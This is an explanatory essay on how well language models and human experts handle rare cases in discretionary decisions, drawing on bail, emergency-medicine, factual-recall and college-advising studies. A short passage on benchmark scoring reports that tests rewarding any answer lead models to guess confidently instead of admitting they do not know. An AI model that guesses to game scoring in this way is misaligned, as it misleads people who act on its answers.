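# Rare cases and the limits of language models in discretionary judgement

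## Discretion and the kinds of rare case

Discretion is the authority to decide a case by one's own judgement where rules or scores do not settle it. A college adviser uses it when she tells a struggling student to put off a course that the degree plan lists for this term, as does a judge when he releases a defendant whose record would usually mean bail. Doctors and social workers have it too. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now answer many of the questions that people bring to these experts, which raises the question of whether they could also make the decisions.

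A common objection to using language models for discretionary judgement is that institutions grant discretion largely because of rare cases, which a system that learns from common cases will handle badly. A 2025 paper raises this objection about college advising. A rare case here is one unlike most of those that a decision-maker or a model has encountered. The objection assumes that models do worse on rare cases and that experts do well on them, and both assumptions need checking.

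### Why institutions grant discretion

The political scientist Michael Lipsky gave the best-known account of discretion in public services. In *Toward a Theory of Street-Level Bureaucracy*, Lipsky (1969) used the term "street-level bureaucrats" for public employees, such as police officers, teachers and lower-court judges, who constantly deal with citizens, work with considerable independence and can greatly affect those citizens' lives.

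In *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, Lipsky (1980) asked why workers in these jobs still have discretion when removing it would, in theory, eliminate many of the problems he saw. One reason he gave is that some situations are too complicated for instructions written in advance. No manual can cover how a police officer should intervene in every hostile encounter. Another is that the public wants compassion and flexibility from its agencies as well as impartiality. People expect a court to respond to the circumstances of a particular offence, and a teacher to notice what a particular child could do. Lipsky also argued that discretion supports workers' self-regard and encourages clients to believe that their well-being depends on the worker, which helps make the welfare state legitimate to both. This last reason has little to do with the cases themselves, so it would remain even if a machine decided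 every case correctly.

Adding rules does not necessarily reduce discretion. The welfare regulations that Lipsky described were so long, and changed so often, that staff could enforce them only selectively.

Lawyers draw a related distinction between rules and standards. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes them by when their content is decided, which for a rule is before people act and for a standard is afterwards, when an official applies it. A speed limit of 50 is a rule, and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. The speed limit is easy to apply, but it prohibits speeding to get a dying passenger to hospital and allows driving at 45 in thick fog. Legislators could write an exception for each of these situations, but drafting one is worth the effort mainly when the situation recurs. Much of the rest is left to standards, and so to the discretion of the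 officials who apply them.

Giving officials discretion doesn't guarantee that unusual cases get the attention it is meant to allow. Much of Lipsky's book describes workers who sort people into categories and process them in bulk because they have huge caseloads and too little time. In many offices, then, a model would replace a hurried official following a routine.

Recent evidence from bail hearings fits that picture. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines 22,361 decisions made by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, between 2020 and 2025. At each hearing the magistrate listened to both sides and then chose between release on a personal bond and a cash amount. For each magistrate the researchers fitted small decision trees, short chains of yes-or-no questions about matters such as age and earlier warrants. For 17 of the 21 magistrates, a tree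 at most five questions deep reproduced at least 85% of the decisions. This somewhat overstates the trees' accuracy, because the researchers had first removed the cases that no good tree could predict, about 18% of the total. Even so, many of the decisions that the law treats as individual judgement followed a formula.

### Five ways a case can be rare

Cases can be rare for different reasons, and a model that handles one kind may fail at another. The later sections use the following list.

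1. Rare facts: the facts of the case seldom appear in the text from which a model learned, as when a patient has a disease that doctors have described only a few dozen times.
2. Unusual combinations: each fact is common but the facts seldom occur together, as when a student is a veteran, a single parent and a former nursing trainee who now wants to study physics.
3. Broken legs: one fact overturns the usual answer, as when the standard remedy for a complaint is dangerous for a patient who takes a particular other medicine.
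4. Missing facts: the decisive fact is not in the record, as when a tenant in arrears has told only her caseworker that her partner controls her bank account.
5. Exceptions and gaps: no settled rule covers the case, or the rule calls for an exception, as when an office must decide whether a grandmother who has raised a child without legal papers counts as the parent.

The broken-leg example comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl, who in 1954 imagined an equation that gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema on a particular night. Anyone who learns that the professor has just broken his leg will drop the prediction. The equation has no term for broken legs because they are too rare for anyone to estimate their effect on cinema-going.

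Unusual combinations are much more common than the name suggests. In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) studied 2,893 patients who came to emergency rooms with acute bleeding in the gut. Doctors can use a standard risk score with nine inputs to help decide whom to admit. Grouping patients with identical inputs produced 669 groups, most with only a handful of people, so nine ordinary facts were enough to make most patients nearly unique. These patients are not necessarily hard to treat, because a doctor or a score can often add up familiar risks even when the exact combination is new. A combination causes trouble when the facts interact, so that together they require a response that none of them would require alone.

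The same hospital data also provide evidence about missing facts. A formula can't distinguish two patients with identical inputs, so if doctors can tell which one will come to harm, they must be using information outside the score, perhaps from examining the patients. Alur and colleagues found signs that doctors do add such information on average, although the score was highly competitive with them overall. The groups were too small to show which patients benefited from a doctor's opinion.

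In Harris County, Manchanda and colleagues read the paperwork for 100 of the decisions that no good tree could predict. Every one traced back to a problem with the data: an error on the form, a charge or custody record from another county, or a detail that had come out at the hearing. In two family assault cases with similar database entries, the magistrate released one defendant but not the other because the other's attack was much more violent. The researchers treated such cases as noise and excluded them, which made sense for their purpose. But the cases decided by a detail from the hearing are the worrying ones for anyone who wants to replace the magistrate. The reasons come from the magistrates' own notes, though, and the reason on a form may not be the real reason for the decision.

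Tests of language models tend not to cover missing facts at all, because most use vignettes (written case descriptions). An early example from the AI company Anthropic, *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023), put 70 kinds of decision to Claude 2.0, which Anthropic has long since replaced. These included granting parole, public housing and welfare benefits. The study tested whether the answers changed with a person's age, race or gender, so it sensibly required each decision to rest only on the information in the question. This meant that no decisive fact could lie outside the text.

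Each kind of rarity needs its own remedy. Retrieval, which means looking up documents and giving them to the model with the question, can supply a rare fact only if someone has written it down. Otherwise, someone has to ask the right question and be trusted with the answer, which a model may or may not be able to do. With exceptions and gaps, more information may not settle the matter. *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues, 2021) counts value judgements as one component of discretion, alongside professional expertise and rules of thumb, and observes that public services define a good outcome poorly and inconsistently. Where a good outcome is poorly defined, a tester may have no answer key for marking either the model or the official.

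### How well experts handle exceptions

Meehl's book is better known for its evidence against expert judgement than for the broken leg, which people often cite in defence of experts. In the 1940s many psychologists held that statistics about a group could not settle an individual's case. Gordon Allport argued that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, a particular delinquent from a broken home does not necessarily have an 80% chance of doing so. Meehl compared predictions that experts made from their overall impression of a person with predictions from simple formulas. The formulas usually did at least as well. *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reproduces a 1996 preface in which he reported that no more than 5% of 136 later studies, from many fields, were exceptions.

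A formula with no term for broken legs can beat a person who can see them. The usual explanation is that experts treat too many cases as broken legs. Suppose a formula gets 90 of 100 yes-or-no predictions right, and an expert overrules it in 20 cases. If she chose those 20 at random, she would on average correct two errors and introduce eighteen. To come out ahead, she has to be right in more than half of her overrides, which is hard when the formula is wrong only one time in ten.

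*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, a large study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, examined bail decisions in which judges could overrule an algorithm's recommendation. Such decisions are hard to score because nobody finds out how a detained defendant would have behaved if released, so the researchers developed statistical methods to deal with that gap. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. Some judges can therefore spot exceptions, at least in this setting, but a job title is a poor guide to who has that skill.

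The magistrates in Harris County also often disagreed with one another. When Manchanda and colleagues matched similar cases, a single magistrate reached the same outcome about 76% of the time, but two different magistrates did so only about 55% of the time, which is close to chance. Some matched cases will have differed in ways that only the hearing revealed, but this affects both figures, so it does not easily explain the gap between them. Part of what defendants experience as individual treatment seems to depend on which magistrate they get.

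These findings concern people and simple formulas, and they do not show that a language model would do better. They mean that a model's failures on rare cases count against it only if the expert does better on the same cases, so researchers have to measure the expert's performance as well.

### How an average hides rare cases

Most published comparisons give a single accuracy figure, which can hide how well a model handles rare cases. A hypothetical model might decide 1,000 cases, of which 950 are routine, meaning that the usual rule or pattern settles them correctly, and 50 are rare.

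| | Cases | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 950 | 931 | 19 | 98% |
| Rare | 50 | 30 | 20 | 60% |
| All | 1,000 | 961 | 39 | 96.1% |

Overall accuracy is 96.1%, but 20 of the 39 errors are in the 50 rare cases. About half of the errors therefore affect a twentieth of the people involved.

An average can also rank two decision-makers misleadingly. Suppose an expert gets 96% of the routine cases right, missing some because she is tired, and 90% of the rare ones. Her 43 errors give her an overall accuracy of 95.7%, slightly below the model's, but she makes only five errors on the rare cases while the model makes twenty. An expert who treats too many cases as exceptions could just as easily do worse than the model both overall and on the rare cases, and overall accuracy would not distinguish her from the first expert.

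Reporting the rare cases separately helps only if a test contains enough of them. A random sample of 100 cases from this population would include about five rare ones. Even if a test included all 50 rare cases, a score of 60% would be compatible with a true rate from roughly 46% to 74%. Testers who care about rare cases have to decide beforehand what counts as rare and collect those cases deliberately.

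### Why a model's answers lean towards the common

People suspect that language models in particular will struggle with rare cases because of how developers build them. A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for each word, or piece of a word, that could come next. During training, a program goes through an enormous amount of text, compares the model's probabilities with the word that actually follows, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that word slightly more probable. Developers then train the model further on examples of good answers, on people's ratings, and on tasks whose results a computer can check.

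Each time a pattern occurs in the training text, it shifts the model's parameters in the same direction. A pattern that occurs a million times therefore has far more effect than a fact that occurs twice, and later adjustments may well erase the effect of the rare fact. When a new question differs from a familiar one in only one detail, the model will tend to give the familiar answer unless that detail affects the output strongly enough to outweigh it.

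This tendency is not a fixed limit, because models also learn general patterns that apply to situations nobody has written about, and newer models can work through a problem at length before they answer. How much of the tendency remains has to be measured for each model. Researchers have measured it most directly for factual recall, where accuracy rises with the number of training documents that mention the fact.

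## Rare facts and how often a model has read them

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) asked how many documents about a fact a model has to read before it can answer a question about it. The "long tail" consists of the many facts that are each rare but together make up a sizeable share of the whole. The models they tested are now several generations old, but later work still starts from their findings.

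### Counting the documents

Each model's training text ran to hundreds of gigabytes, too much to search by hand, so the researchers used a program that recognises the names of people, places and things. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", the program counted every document that mentioned both Dante and Florence. Processing 2.1 terabytes of text took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores.

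A document can mention Dante and Florence without giving his birthplace. Of 300 matched documents that the researchers read, 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant, so the counts are rough. Counting mentions of a single term, such as Dante or Florence, was worse. For facts with fewer than five matching documents, it did not predict whether a model would answer correctly.

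The models then answered trivia questions from memory. BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), correctly answered about 25% of questions that had roughly 10 relevant training documents and more than 55% of those that had 10,000. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, it was over four times as accurate as the version with 560 million parameters.

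Questions about rare facts do not seem to be inherently harder. People who answered a similar set of questions with the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them did best on the facts that appeared in the fewest documents. The questions were therefore easy for people who had the right page, though the test did not measure what people know from memory.

To test whether the documents caused the accuracy, the researchers trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on a large collection of web text. They picked 100 questions from each frequency band, deleted every document relevant to them (about 30% of the collection), and trained a second model on the rest. The second model did much worse on questions that had originally had many relevant documents. Both models did badly on questions that had had few, so there was little accuracy to lose. The experiment is good evidence that training on many documents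 about a fact helps a model learn it, but it is less informative about what would help with rare facts.

Kandpal and colleagues also estimated how large a model would have to be to know rare facts. On questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, accuracy rose by about the same amount each time the model became ten times larger. Extrapolating from that trend, they calculated that a BLOOM model would need more than 10^18 parameters to match people, over five million times the size of BLOOM-176B. In their introduction they mention 10^15, a thousand times less, so the estimate is evidently imprecise. They did not expect more text to help much either, because different web collections tend to cover the same facts.

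Retrieval worked much better. When the researchers gave a family of smaller models the Wikipedia passage containing the answer, accuracy rose sharply, and the models now did best on the rare facts, as people had. In a more realistic version, a keyword search chose three Wikipedia paragraphs for each question. This helped at every level of frequency and helped most on rare facts, although the search was slightly worse at finding passages about them.

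### Facts that appear only once

When asked for a fact it has never learned, a model often makes up an answer instead of saying that it doesn't know. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Their explanation starts with arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern. Birthdays are a good example, because knowing a million of them doesn't help you work out another. Suppose the training text contains 100 million statements of somebody's birthday. Of these, 80 million are about people whose birthdays appear more than once, and 20 million are about people whose birthday appears exactly once, perhaps in an obituary. The researchers call the share of statements that appear once the singleton rate, which here is 20%.

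This share matters because of a statistical rule that goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of a birdwatcher's sightings are of species she has seen only once, the chance that her next bird will be a new species is about a fifth. Likewise, if people ask about birthdays as often as the text mentions them, about 20% of the questions will concern someone the model has never read about. Any date it gives for such a person has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Even a model that had memorised every birthday in its training text would therefore get nearly 20% of the answers wrong if it always named a date.

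The theorem puts a lower limit on the error rate:

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

In this formula, s is the singleton rate, E is the number of possible wrong answers (364 for a birthday) and N is the number of training statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, here meaning the gap between the probabilities the model gives its answers and how often such answers occur in the training text. With the numbers above, the limit is 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015 − δ, or about 18% for a well-calibrated model.

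The limit applies only to base models, which have been through just the first stage of training, where they learn to predict text. Developers can later train a model to answer "I don't know". This makes δ larger, and the theorem then no longer guarantees any errors. Kalai and colleagues themselves reject the popular claim that made-up answers are inevitable in every language model.

Second, the facts have to be arbitrary. Kalai and Vempala's proof of an earlier version, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), assumes that no unseen statement is much more likely to be true than any other, as *Innovation* (2026) explains. Many facts that professionals use are not arbitrary. A doctor who knows which enzyme a patient lacks can work out some of the symptoms of a disease she has never seen, and a model may be able to do the same. The deadline for appeals at a particular housing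 office is more like a birthday, which can't be worked out from other facts.

### Why tests reward guessing

Later training could teach models to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, discourage it. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 30% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and abstaining earns none, so developers who want high scores end up with models that guess. Of ten popular benchmarks the researchers checked, nine marked answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining.

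*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes that each test state a confidence threshold t and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 75%, the deduction is three points. A guess with a 30% chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8, so the model does better to abstain and score zero. Some newer tests already penalise errors, including *AA-Omniscience* (2025), which gives a wrong answer a lower score than an admission of ignorance.

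The choice of marking scheme can change which model looks best. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) tested leading models of the time, without search, on 1,000 questions about obscure facts, such as the date of birth of the Algerian artist Mohammed Racim. Newer models have replaced the three shown here.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No definite answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3% | 43.6% | 1.1% |
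| GPT-5 | 50.9% | 43.7% | 5.4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2% | 16.3% | 64.5% |

Claude Opus 4 comes a distant last when models are ranked only by right answers, but it would come first if each wrong answer lost a model one and a half points. A caseworker who will act on the answer may well prefer the model that makes fewer mistakes, although one that declines two questions in three would often be useless to her. Whether a model is unsure about the cases it would get wrong is a separate matter, which affects how an office could divide work between models and people.

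### Recall in newer models

Scores like these come from questions chosen to be hard, so they do not mean that models get half of ordinary factual questions wrong. Haas and colleagues discarded questions that all the leading models could answer. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) used a set of open models to select its 2,104 questions for difficulty.

Haas and colleagues report that performance on SimpleQA Verified was nearly perfect with search tools. So by 2025, retrieval had more or less solved the problem of obscure facts that are on the web. The test could not show what happens when a fact is not written down anywhere, because it drew on questions whose answers each had at least two supporting web pages.

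Without search, newer models still do worse on rare facts, but the reason seems to have changed. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) separated facts that a model has not stored from facts that it has stored but can't produce when asked. To test storage, they gave the model a Wikipedia passage that stopped just before the fact and had it continue the text. To test recall, they asked four questions without the passage, and the model had to answer all four reliably. Two of the questions reversed the fact, so a model that could say where the band Oasis played its first gig also had to say which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

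GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored between 95% and 98% of 2,150 facts. They failed to recall 26% to 34% of the facts when they had to answer immediately, and 11% to 12% when they could reason at length first. Gemini 3 Pro's recall depended on a fact's popularity, which the researchers judged by visits to its Wikipedia page.

| Gemini 3 Pro | Least-visited fifth of pages | Most-visited fifth of pages |
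|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 94.5% | 99.5% |
| Stored facts recalled immediately | 63.3% | 84.6% |
| Stored facts recalled after reasoning | 83.4% | 95.9% |

Much of the difficulty in the strongest models now lies in recalling facts they have stored, and extra reasoning time helps most with the rare ones. This undermines the 2022 extrapolation, which treated a wrong answer as a sign that the model was too small to hold the fact. However, even a little-visited Wikipedia page is prominent compared with the transfer rules of a single nursing college, so the storage figures for professional knowledge could be much lower.

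Model size also matters. *Beyond Questions* (2026) scored models on how accurate their facts were and how many of the relevant facts they supplied. Among ten open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, the combined score rose with the logarithm of model size (a correlation of 0.85). The best model overall, GPT-5.4, scored 0.378 out of 1.

Small models remain very weak on obscure facts. *Beyond Math and Code* (Fan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested four models with between 3 and 8 billion parameters. Before any extra training, they answered only 2% to 6% of the original SimpleQA questions correctly. An agency that has to keep its clients' data on its own computers might be limited to models of about this size. The paper also checked 700 sentences from models' answers against a large body of text, and found that the pattern from 2022 persists. The sentences were correct 24% of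 the time when the two things they linked never appeared together in that text, and 81% of the time when those things appeared together at least 20 times.

A different design may help small models. In *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, a study from Apple, Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues (2026) asked a 1.4-billion-parameter model for the atomic numbers of chemical elements. It was right 17% of the time on the fifth of elements that appeared least in its training text. Accuracy on those elements rose to 83% when the researchers added a large bank of extra parameters, from which the model loads only a small block suited to the topic. They think rare facts survive better there because each block changes only when the model reads about similar subjects, so fewer later documents overwrite them. Atomic numbers are an unusually narrow test, but smaller versions of the model also gained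 five or six percentage points across a broader set of knowledge tests.

### When sources disagree

Most of these tests assume that each question has one correct answer. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked instead at obscure facts on which published sources conflict. They searched the kind of web documents that developers usually filter out of training data, and collected 1,094 questions for which independent sources supported at least two answers. For example, some sources give Mother Teresa's date of birth as 26 August 1910 and others as 27 August.

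Kimi K3, the best of 32 models, gave all the documented answers to 52.4% of the questions, compared with 45.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 37.8% for Claude Sonnet 5. The strongest models failed completely only 2% to 3% of the time. Nearly all their other incomplete responses gave one version and left out another. For 206 questions, none of the 32 models gave every version.

Document counts help explain the omissions. Models were less likely to fail completely when more documents supported the more common version, and more likely to give both versions when more documents supported the rarer one. These are only associations, because developers rarely disclose what their models were trained on, and Pan and colleagues had to use a public collection as a stand-in.

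The rarer version of a fact may be a mistake that one website copied from another, so leaving it out is not always a fault. The omission is more worrying when an official needs to know that the fact is in dispute. On government and civic affairs, the models gave complete answers only 12.0% of the time on average, compared with 38.7% for people, organisations and events.

### What retrieval can reach

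Facts are rare for different reasons, and the reason affects how easily a search can find them. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a review of earlier research, sorts rare knowledge into four overlapping groups: linguistic, cultural, domain-specific and temporal. The domain-specific group includes rare diseases, local statutes and the procedural rules of lower courts. The temporal group includes events after a model's training ended and history that few people now write about.

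A search tool can easily find a benefit rule that changed last month if the agency has published it. It helps less when the client's way of speaking is the rare thing. Badhe and colleagues cite research in which models failed at reasoning tasks in African American Vernacular English that they could solve in standard English, and those failures were not caused by a missing document. The same category of domain-specific knowledge also includes working practices that experts seldom write down, so a search can't find those either.

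### From recall to judgement

Even where retrieval works, these trivia experiments do not measure whether a model can recognise that an obscure rule or a rare disease might be involved before searching for it. The question about Mohammed Racim names the man and asks for his date of birth, so it is clear what to look up. In professional work, a client does not usually arrive with the relevant question already written, so someone has to work out what to search for.

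These studies do not compare models with experts either. The people in the 2022 study had the relevant text in front of them, while the models they outperformed answered without it. A housing officer would know far fewer obscure facts than GPT-5, but she might know more about how her own office handles late applications.

The number of documents about a fact is also a poor guide to the other four kinds of rare case. A dangerous interaction between two medicines may appear in thousands of documents. A model could describe it perfectly when asked and still recommend one of the medicines, as the usual remedy, to a patient who mentions the other in passing. In an unusual combination, each fact is already common on its own. Retrieval cannot supply a fact missing from the record or settle a case that no rule covers.

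## What college advisers at Georgia State knew that the data did not

A student may tell her adviser a fact that is missing from her record. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) calls this non-algorithmic information, meaning information that bears on the outcome and that a person can learn, but that the algorithm's data do not contain. The paper examined how advisers at Georgia State University used such information. It also raised the objection about rare cases in college advising.

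### The MAAPS trial

The advisers took part in an experiment called Monitoring Advising Analytics to Promote Success (MAAPS). In 2016, eleven large public universities in the United States identified new students who had low incomes or were the first in their families to go to college. Evaluators from the research organisation Ithaka S+R randomly assigned about half of more than 10,000 such students to a MAAPS adviser and left the rest with the usual advising. Most MAAPS advisers started with 150 students or fewer. They reviewed each student's degree plan regularly and stepped in early when a computer system raised an alert.

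Georgia State led the project and already had long experience with alerts. According to Academic Impressions' *How Georgia State University Plans to Use Predictive Analytics*, it was tracking all 30,000 of its students for more than 800 mistakes it had identified. In the trial, 520 of its students had a MAAPS adviser and 517 had a standard one. Five specially trained advisers worked on the programme, three at a time. Their software showed them a risk rating for each student, which the students could not see.

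Two reports, both titled *MAAPS Advising Experiment*, each analysed 964 of the Georgia State students. The first (Rossman, Alamuddin and colleagues, 2021) gave the results after four years, and the second (Rossman, Kurzweil and Lewis, 2023) gave the results after six.

| Georgia State | MAAPS adviser | Standard adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Grade average after four years | 3.10 | 2.94 |
| Credits after four years | 91.1 | 85.5 |
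| Graduated within four years | 33% | 29% |
| Graduated within six years | 68% | 61% |

The four-year difference in graduation could easily be due to chance. The six-year difference is statistically significant, but the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 13 percentage points. Nearly all of the six-year gain came from Black students, 70% of whom graduated with a MAAPS adviser and 55% without. Among other students, 69% graduated with an adviser and 68% without. Advisers had slightly more contact with Black students, about 23 interactions each over four years compared with 21, but that seems too small a difference to explain much of the gap in gains.

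Across all eleven universities, 70% of students in each group graduated. Only Georgia State saw a significant gain. At the University of California, Riverside, the share of students who had graduated or were still enrolled was five percentage points lower with MAAPS.

One good result among eleven universities might be luck. If the programme had no effect anywhere, there would still be a roughly 18% chance that at least one university would show a graduation difference as statistically unusual as Georgia State's. But Georgia State also ran the programme differently, and Rossman and colleagues offer several explanations for its result.

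One difference is that the other ten universities stopped after three years, while Georgia State carried on until either 2020 or 2022 (the 2023 report gives both dates). Rossman and colleagues found that early gains at Oregon State and Purdue had faded by the end of the fourth year.

Georgia State also made the MAAPS adviser a student's only adviser. Eight other universities kept the student's departmental adviser and added a MAAPS adviser. The departmental advisers sometimes questioned why the MAAPS adviser was there, and students often preferred the adviser they already had. One other university used a single adviser and saw no gain, but it was short of staff and set up its alerts late.

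The number of students per adviser probably mattered too. Georgia State had already cut its ordinary caseload from 700 students to 300, and MAAPS halved that to about 150. Many of the other universities could not keep caseloads near 150 because advisers left. The evaluators also thought Georgia State had better alerts and support systems. Its advisers did not intervene more often than those elsewhere, so the number of contacts does not explain the result.

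The MAAPS trial does not isolate the effect of advisers' judgement, because its students got more planning, closer follow-up and advisers with smaller caseloads all at once. The alerts alone are unlikely to explain the benefit, since Georgia State's standard advisers also used data to decide whom to contact. The extra attention from advisers probably helped, but the trial cannot show how much of the benefit came from advisers knowing things the software had no data on.

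### When an action counts as expert

Schechtman and colleagues tried to answer that question with the MAAPS advisers' logs. After each of 5,269 meetings, the adviser ticked which of 20 actions she had taken, such as telling the student to correct a schedule or see an instructor, and sometimes added a comment.

In one of these meetings, a student explained that a health condition made it hard to walk far, so all the classes had to be close together. The researchers use a case like this to explain what they mean by an "expertly targeted" action. It has to meet three conditions:

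- Effective: the action improves the student's outcome. A schedule with nearby classrooms makes good grades more likely.
- Targeted: the adviser chose it because of non-algorithmic information, here the health condition.
- Heterogeneous: it helps this student more than it would help someone with the same record but no such condition.

The last condition rules out, for example, recommending a course in which everyone gets top marks. That might raise a student's grades, but it would do so whichever student the adviser picked.

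The conditions can also be put in symbols. Let X be the student's record, U the fact that the algorithm lacks, A the action and Y the outcome, where U, A and Y are each 1 for yes and 0 for no. For a student with record x and U = u, the gain from the action is

g(u) = P(Y = 1 | do(A = 1), X = x, U = u) − P(Y = 1 | do(A = 0), X = x, U = u)

Here "do" means that somebody sets the value of A rather than observing it. For a student with U = 1, the action is effective if g(1) is above zero and heterogeneous if g(1) is greater than g(0). It is targeted if the adviser is more likely to take it when U is 1 than when U is 0. Suppose nearby classrooms raise the chance of a good term from 50% to 80% for a student who cannot walk far, but only from 78% to 80% for one who can. Then g(1) is 30 percentage points and g(0) is 2. If the adviser arranges nearby classrooms because of the student's health condition,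 the action is effective, heterogeneous and targeted.

Records of actions and outcomes cannot prove that an adviser has met them. Schechtman and colleagues show this by constructing two situations that leave identical records. With simple numbers filled in, their example has two colleges of 800 students each.

At college A, 400 students have a need that the records do not show. The adviser spots it and recommends a course to all of them and to 200 other students chosen at random. All 400 students with the need do well, as do 100 of the other 200. Nobody without a recommendation does well. At college B there is no hidden need. The adviser recommends the course to 600 students chosen at random. Of those, 500 do well, and nobody else does.

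A researcher looking at either college's records would see that 500 of the 600 students with a recommendation did well and that none of the 200 without one did, even though only the adviser at college A was using knowledge that was not in the records.

### Swapping the advisers' actions

Records can show whether an adviser's actions predict outcomes among students who look alike to an algorithm, which is a weaker finding. Expertly targeted actions will almost always produce this pattern, but it can have other causes, including an effective action that the adviser assigns at random, as at college B.

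To look for the pattern, the researchers adapted a test called ExpertTest from Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*. Alur's group had designed it for predictions and used it to detect the extra information that emergency doctors bring to patients with bleeding in the gut. An adviser's action, unlike a prediction, can change the outcome, so the college version carries an asterisk. ExpertTest* has four steps:

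1. Match. Pair up students in the same term who had nearly the same data when they enrolled, such as school grades, test scores and expected family contribution. Race is left out, because Georgia State's own system does not use it. Each student can appear once per term, and the test of grades used 800 pairs.
2. Score. Choose one of the 20 actions. Give each student a 1 if the adviser took it that term and a 0 if not, and another 1 or 0 for whether the term's grades averaged at least 3.5. The error is the number of students whose two figures differ.
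3. Swap. Toss a coin for each pair. On heads, exchange the two students' actions but leave their outcomes alone. Do this for all the pairs to make one shuffled copy of the records, and make 1,000 copies.
4. Compare. Count the copies with a smaller error than the real records, splitting ties at random. If there are very few, it mattered which student in each pair received the action.

Suppose there are only five pairs, and in each one the adviser recommended tutoring to one student, who did well, and not to the other, who did badly. The error in the real records is zero, and swapping any pair adds two. A shuffled copy can equal the real records only if all five coins come up tails, which has a probability of 1 in 32, or about 3%. So this pattern would be surprising if the recommendations had nothing to do with the outcomes.

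Suppose the adviser recommended tutoring in only one of the five pairs. In the other four, neither student got a recommendation, so swapping the adviser's decisions within the pair changes nothing. Half of all shuffled copies therefore have the same error as the real records, and the test cannot give a significant result, even if the one recommendation kept a student from dropping out.

The same problem affected the real data. Advisers recorded sending a student to disability services only twice, and no swap of that action could have changed the error. They advised seeing a medical professional nine times, which left one informative swap in the test of grades. They recommended a schedule 1,601 times, which left 116 informative swaps. The test is therefore weakest on rare actions, including some that an adviser would take for a student with unusual needs.

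Counting common actions can also hide rare cases. The schedule for the student who could not walk far counts as a recommended schedule, like all the others. The test measures only whether an adviser took an action, not how well she fitted it to the student.

### The five significant actions

The researchers tested each action in both directions. Advisers give some kinds of help mainly to students in trouble, so the help may predict bad outcomes even when it works. They also corrected for the large number of tests. After they removed students with missing data, 424 students and 8,385 actions remained. Five of the 20 kinds of action gave a significant result.

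| Action | Times taken | What it predicted | Comments that gave a reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Develop or review the degree plan | 1,810 | High grades that term | 6 |
| Recommend a schedule | 1,601 | Enrolment the next term | 243 |
| Tell the student to make an appointment | 1,035 | Lower grades that term | 157 |
| Warn about progress towards the degree | 666 | Lower grades that term | 27 |
| Correct the schedule | 503 | Lower grades that term | 36 |

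These five types of action make up 5,615 of the 8,385 actions, or 67%, so Schechtman and colleagues estimate that two out of three actions were plausibly expert. They add that passing the test is necessary for expertise but does not prove it. The figure is best read as an upper estimate because it counts every instance of the five types, including any that advisers took routinely.

The result for recommended schedules is particularly doubtful. Advisers gave a reason for recommending one in 243 comments, and the reason was always that the student had asked to discuss it. A student who asks about next term's classes probably intends to come back, whatever the adviser recommends. The result also loses significance when the students of one adviser, who had filled in the checklist inconsistently, are excluded. The p-value rises from 0.04 to 0.16, although the paper describes its results as unchanged.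 Some of that rise may reflect the smaller sample. Leaving out recommended schedules lowers the 67% to 48%. If work on the degree plan is also left out, because only six comments explain why an adviser did it, the figure falls to 26%.

Another problem is that the test probably exaggerates how much the advisers knew beyond what would have been available to a good algorithm. The researchers matched students only on information the university had when they enrolled. They did not use the grades and credits students earned later, which the university also had on file, and they could not obtain the software's risk ratings. An adviser who saw a failed course on her screen and warned the student about it would therefore seem to have private knowledge.

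However, the test may have missed expertise in the other 15 kinds of action. Advisers gave much the same reasons for telling students to adjust the balance of their courses as for correcting a schedule, yet only the schedule corrections were statistically significant.

The researchers also found nothing advisers did in the first year that predicted who would still be enrolled, or have graduated, after four years. This is not surprising over such a long gap, but it means the analysis does not connect the advisers' judgement to the gain in graduation.

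### What the advisers wrote

The comments are better evidence of what the advisers knew than the test is. One student was in college because of pressure from a father who had never been able to go. The GI Bill, which funds education for veterans and their families, covered the costs, and the student had promised to give the first year a real try. The adviser decided to look for classes that might inspire the student. Another student planned to transfer to Georgia Tech after earning 30 credits, and the adviser warned that not all computer science courses would transfer.

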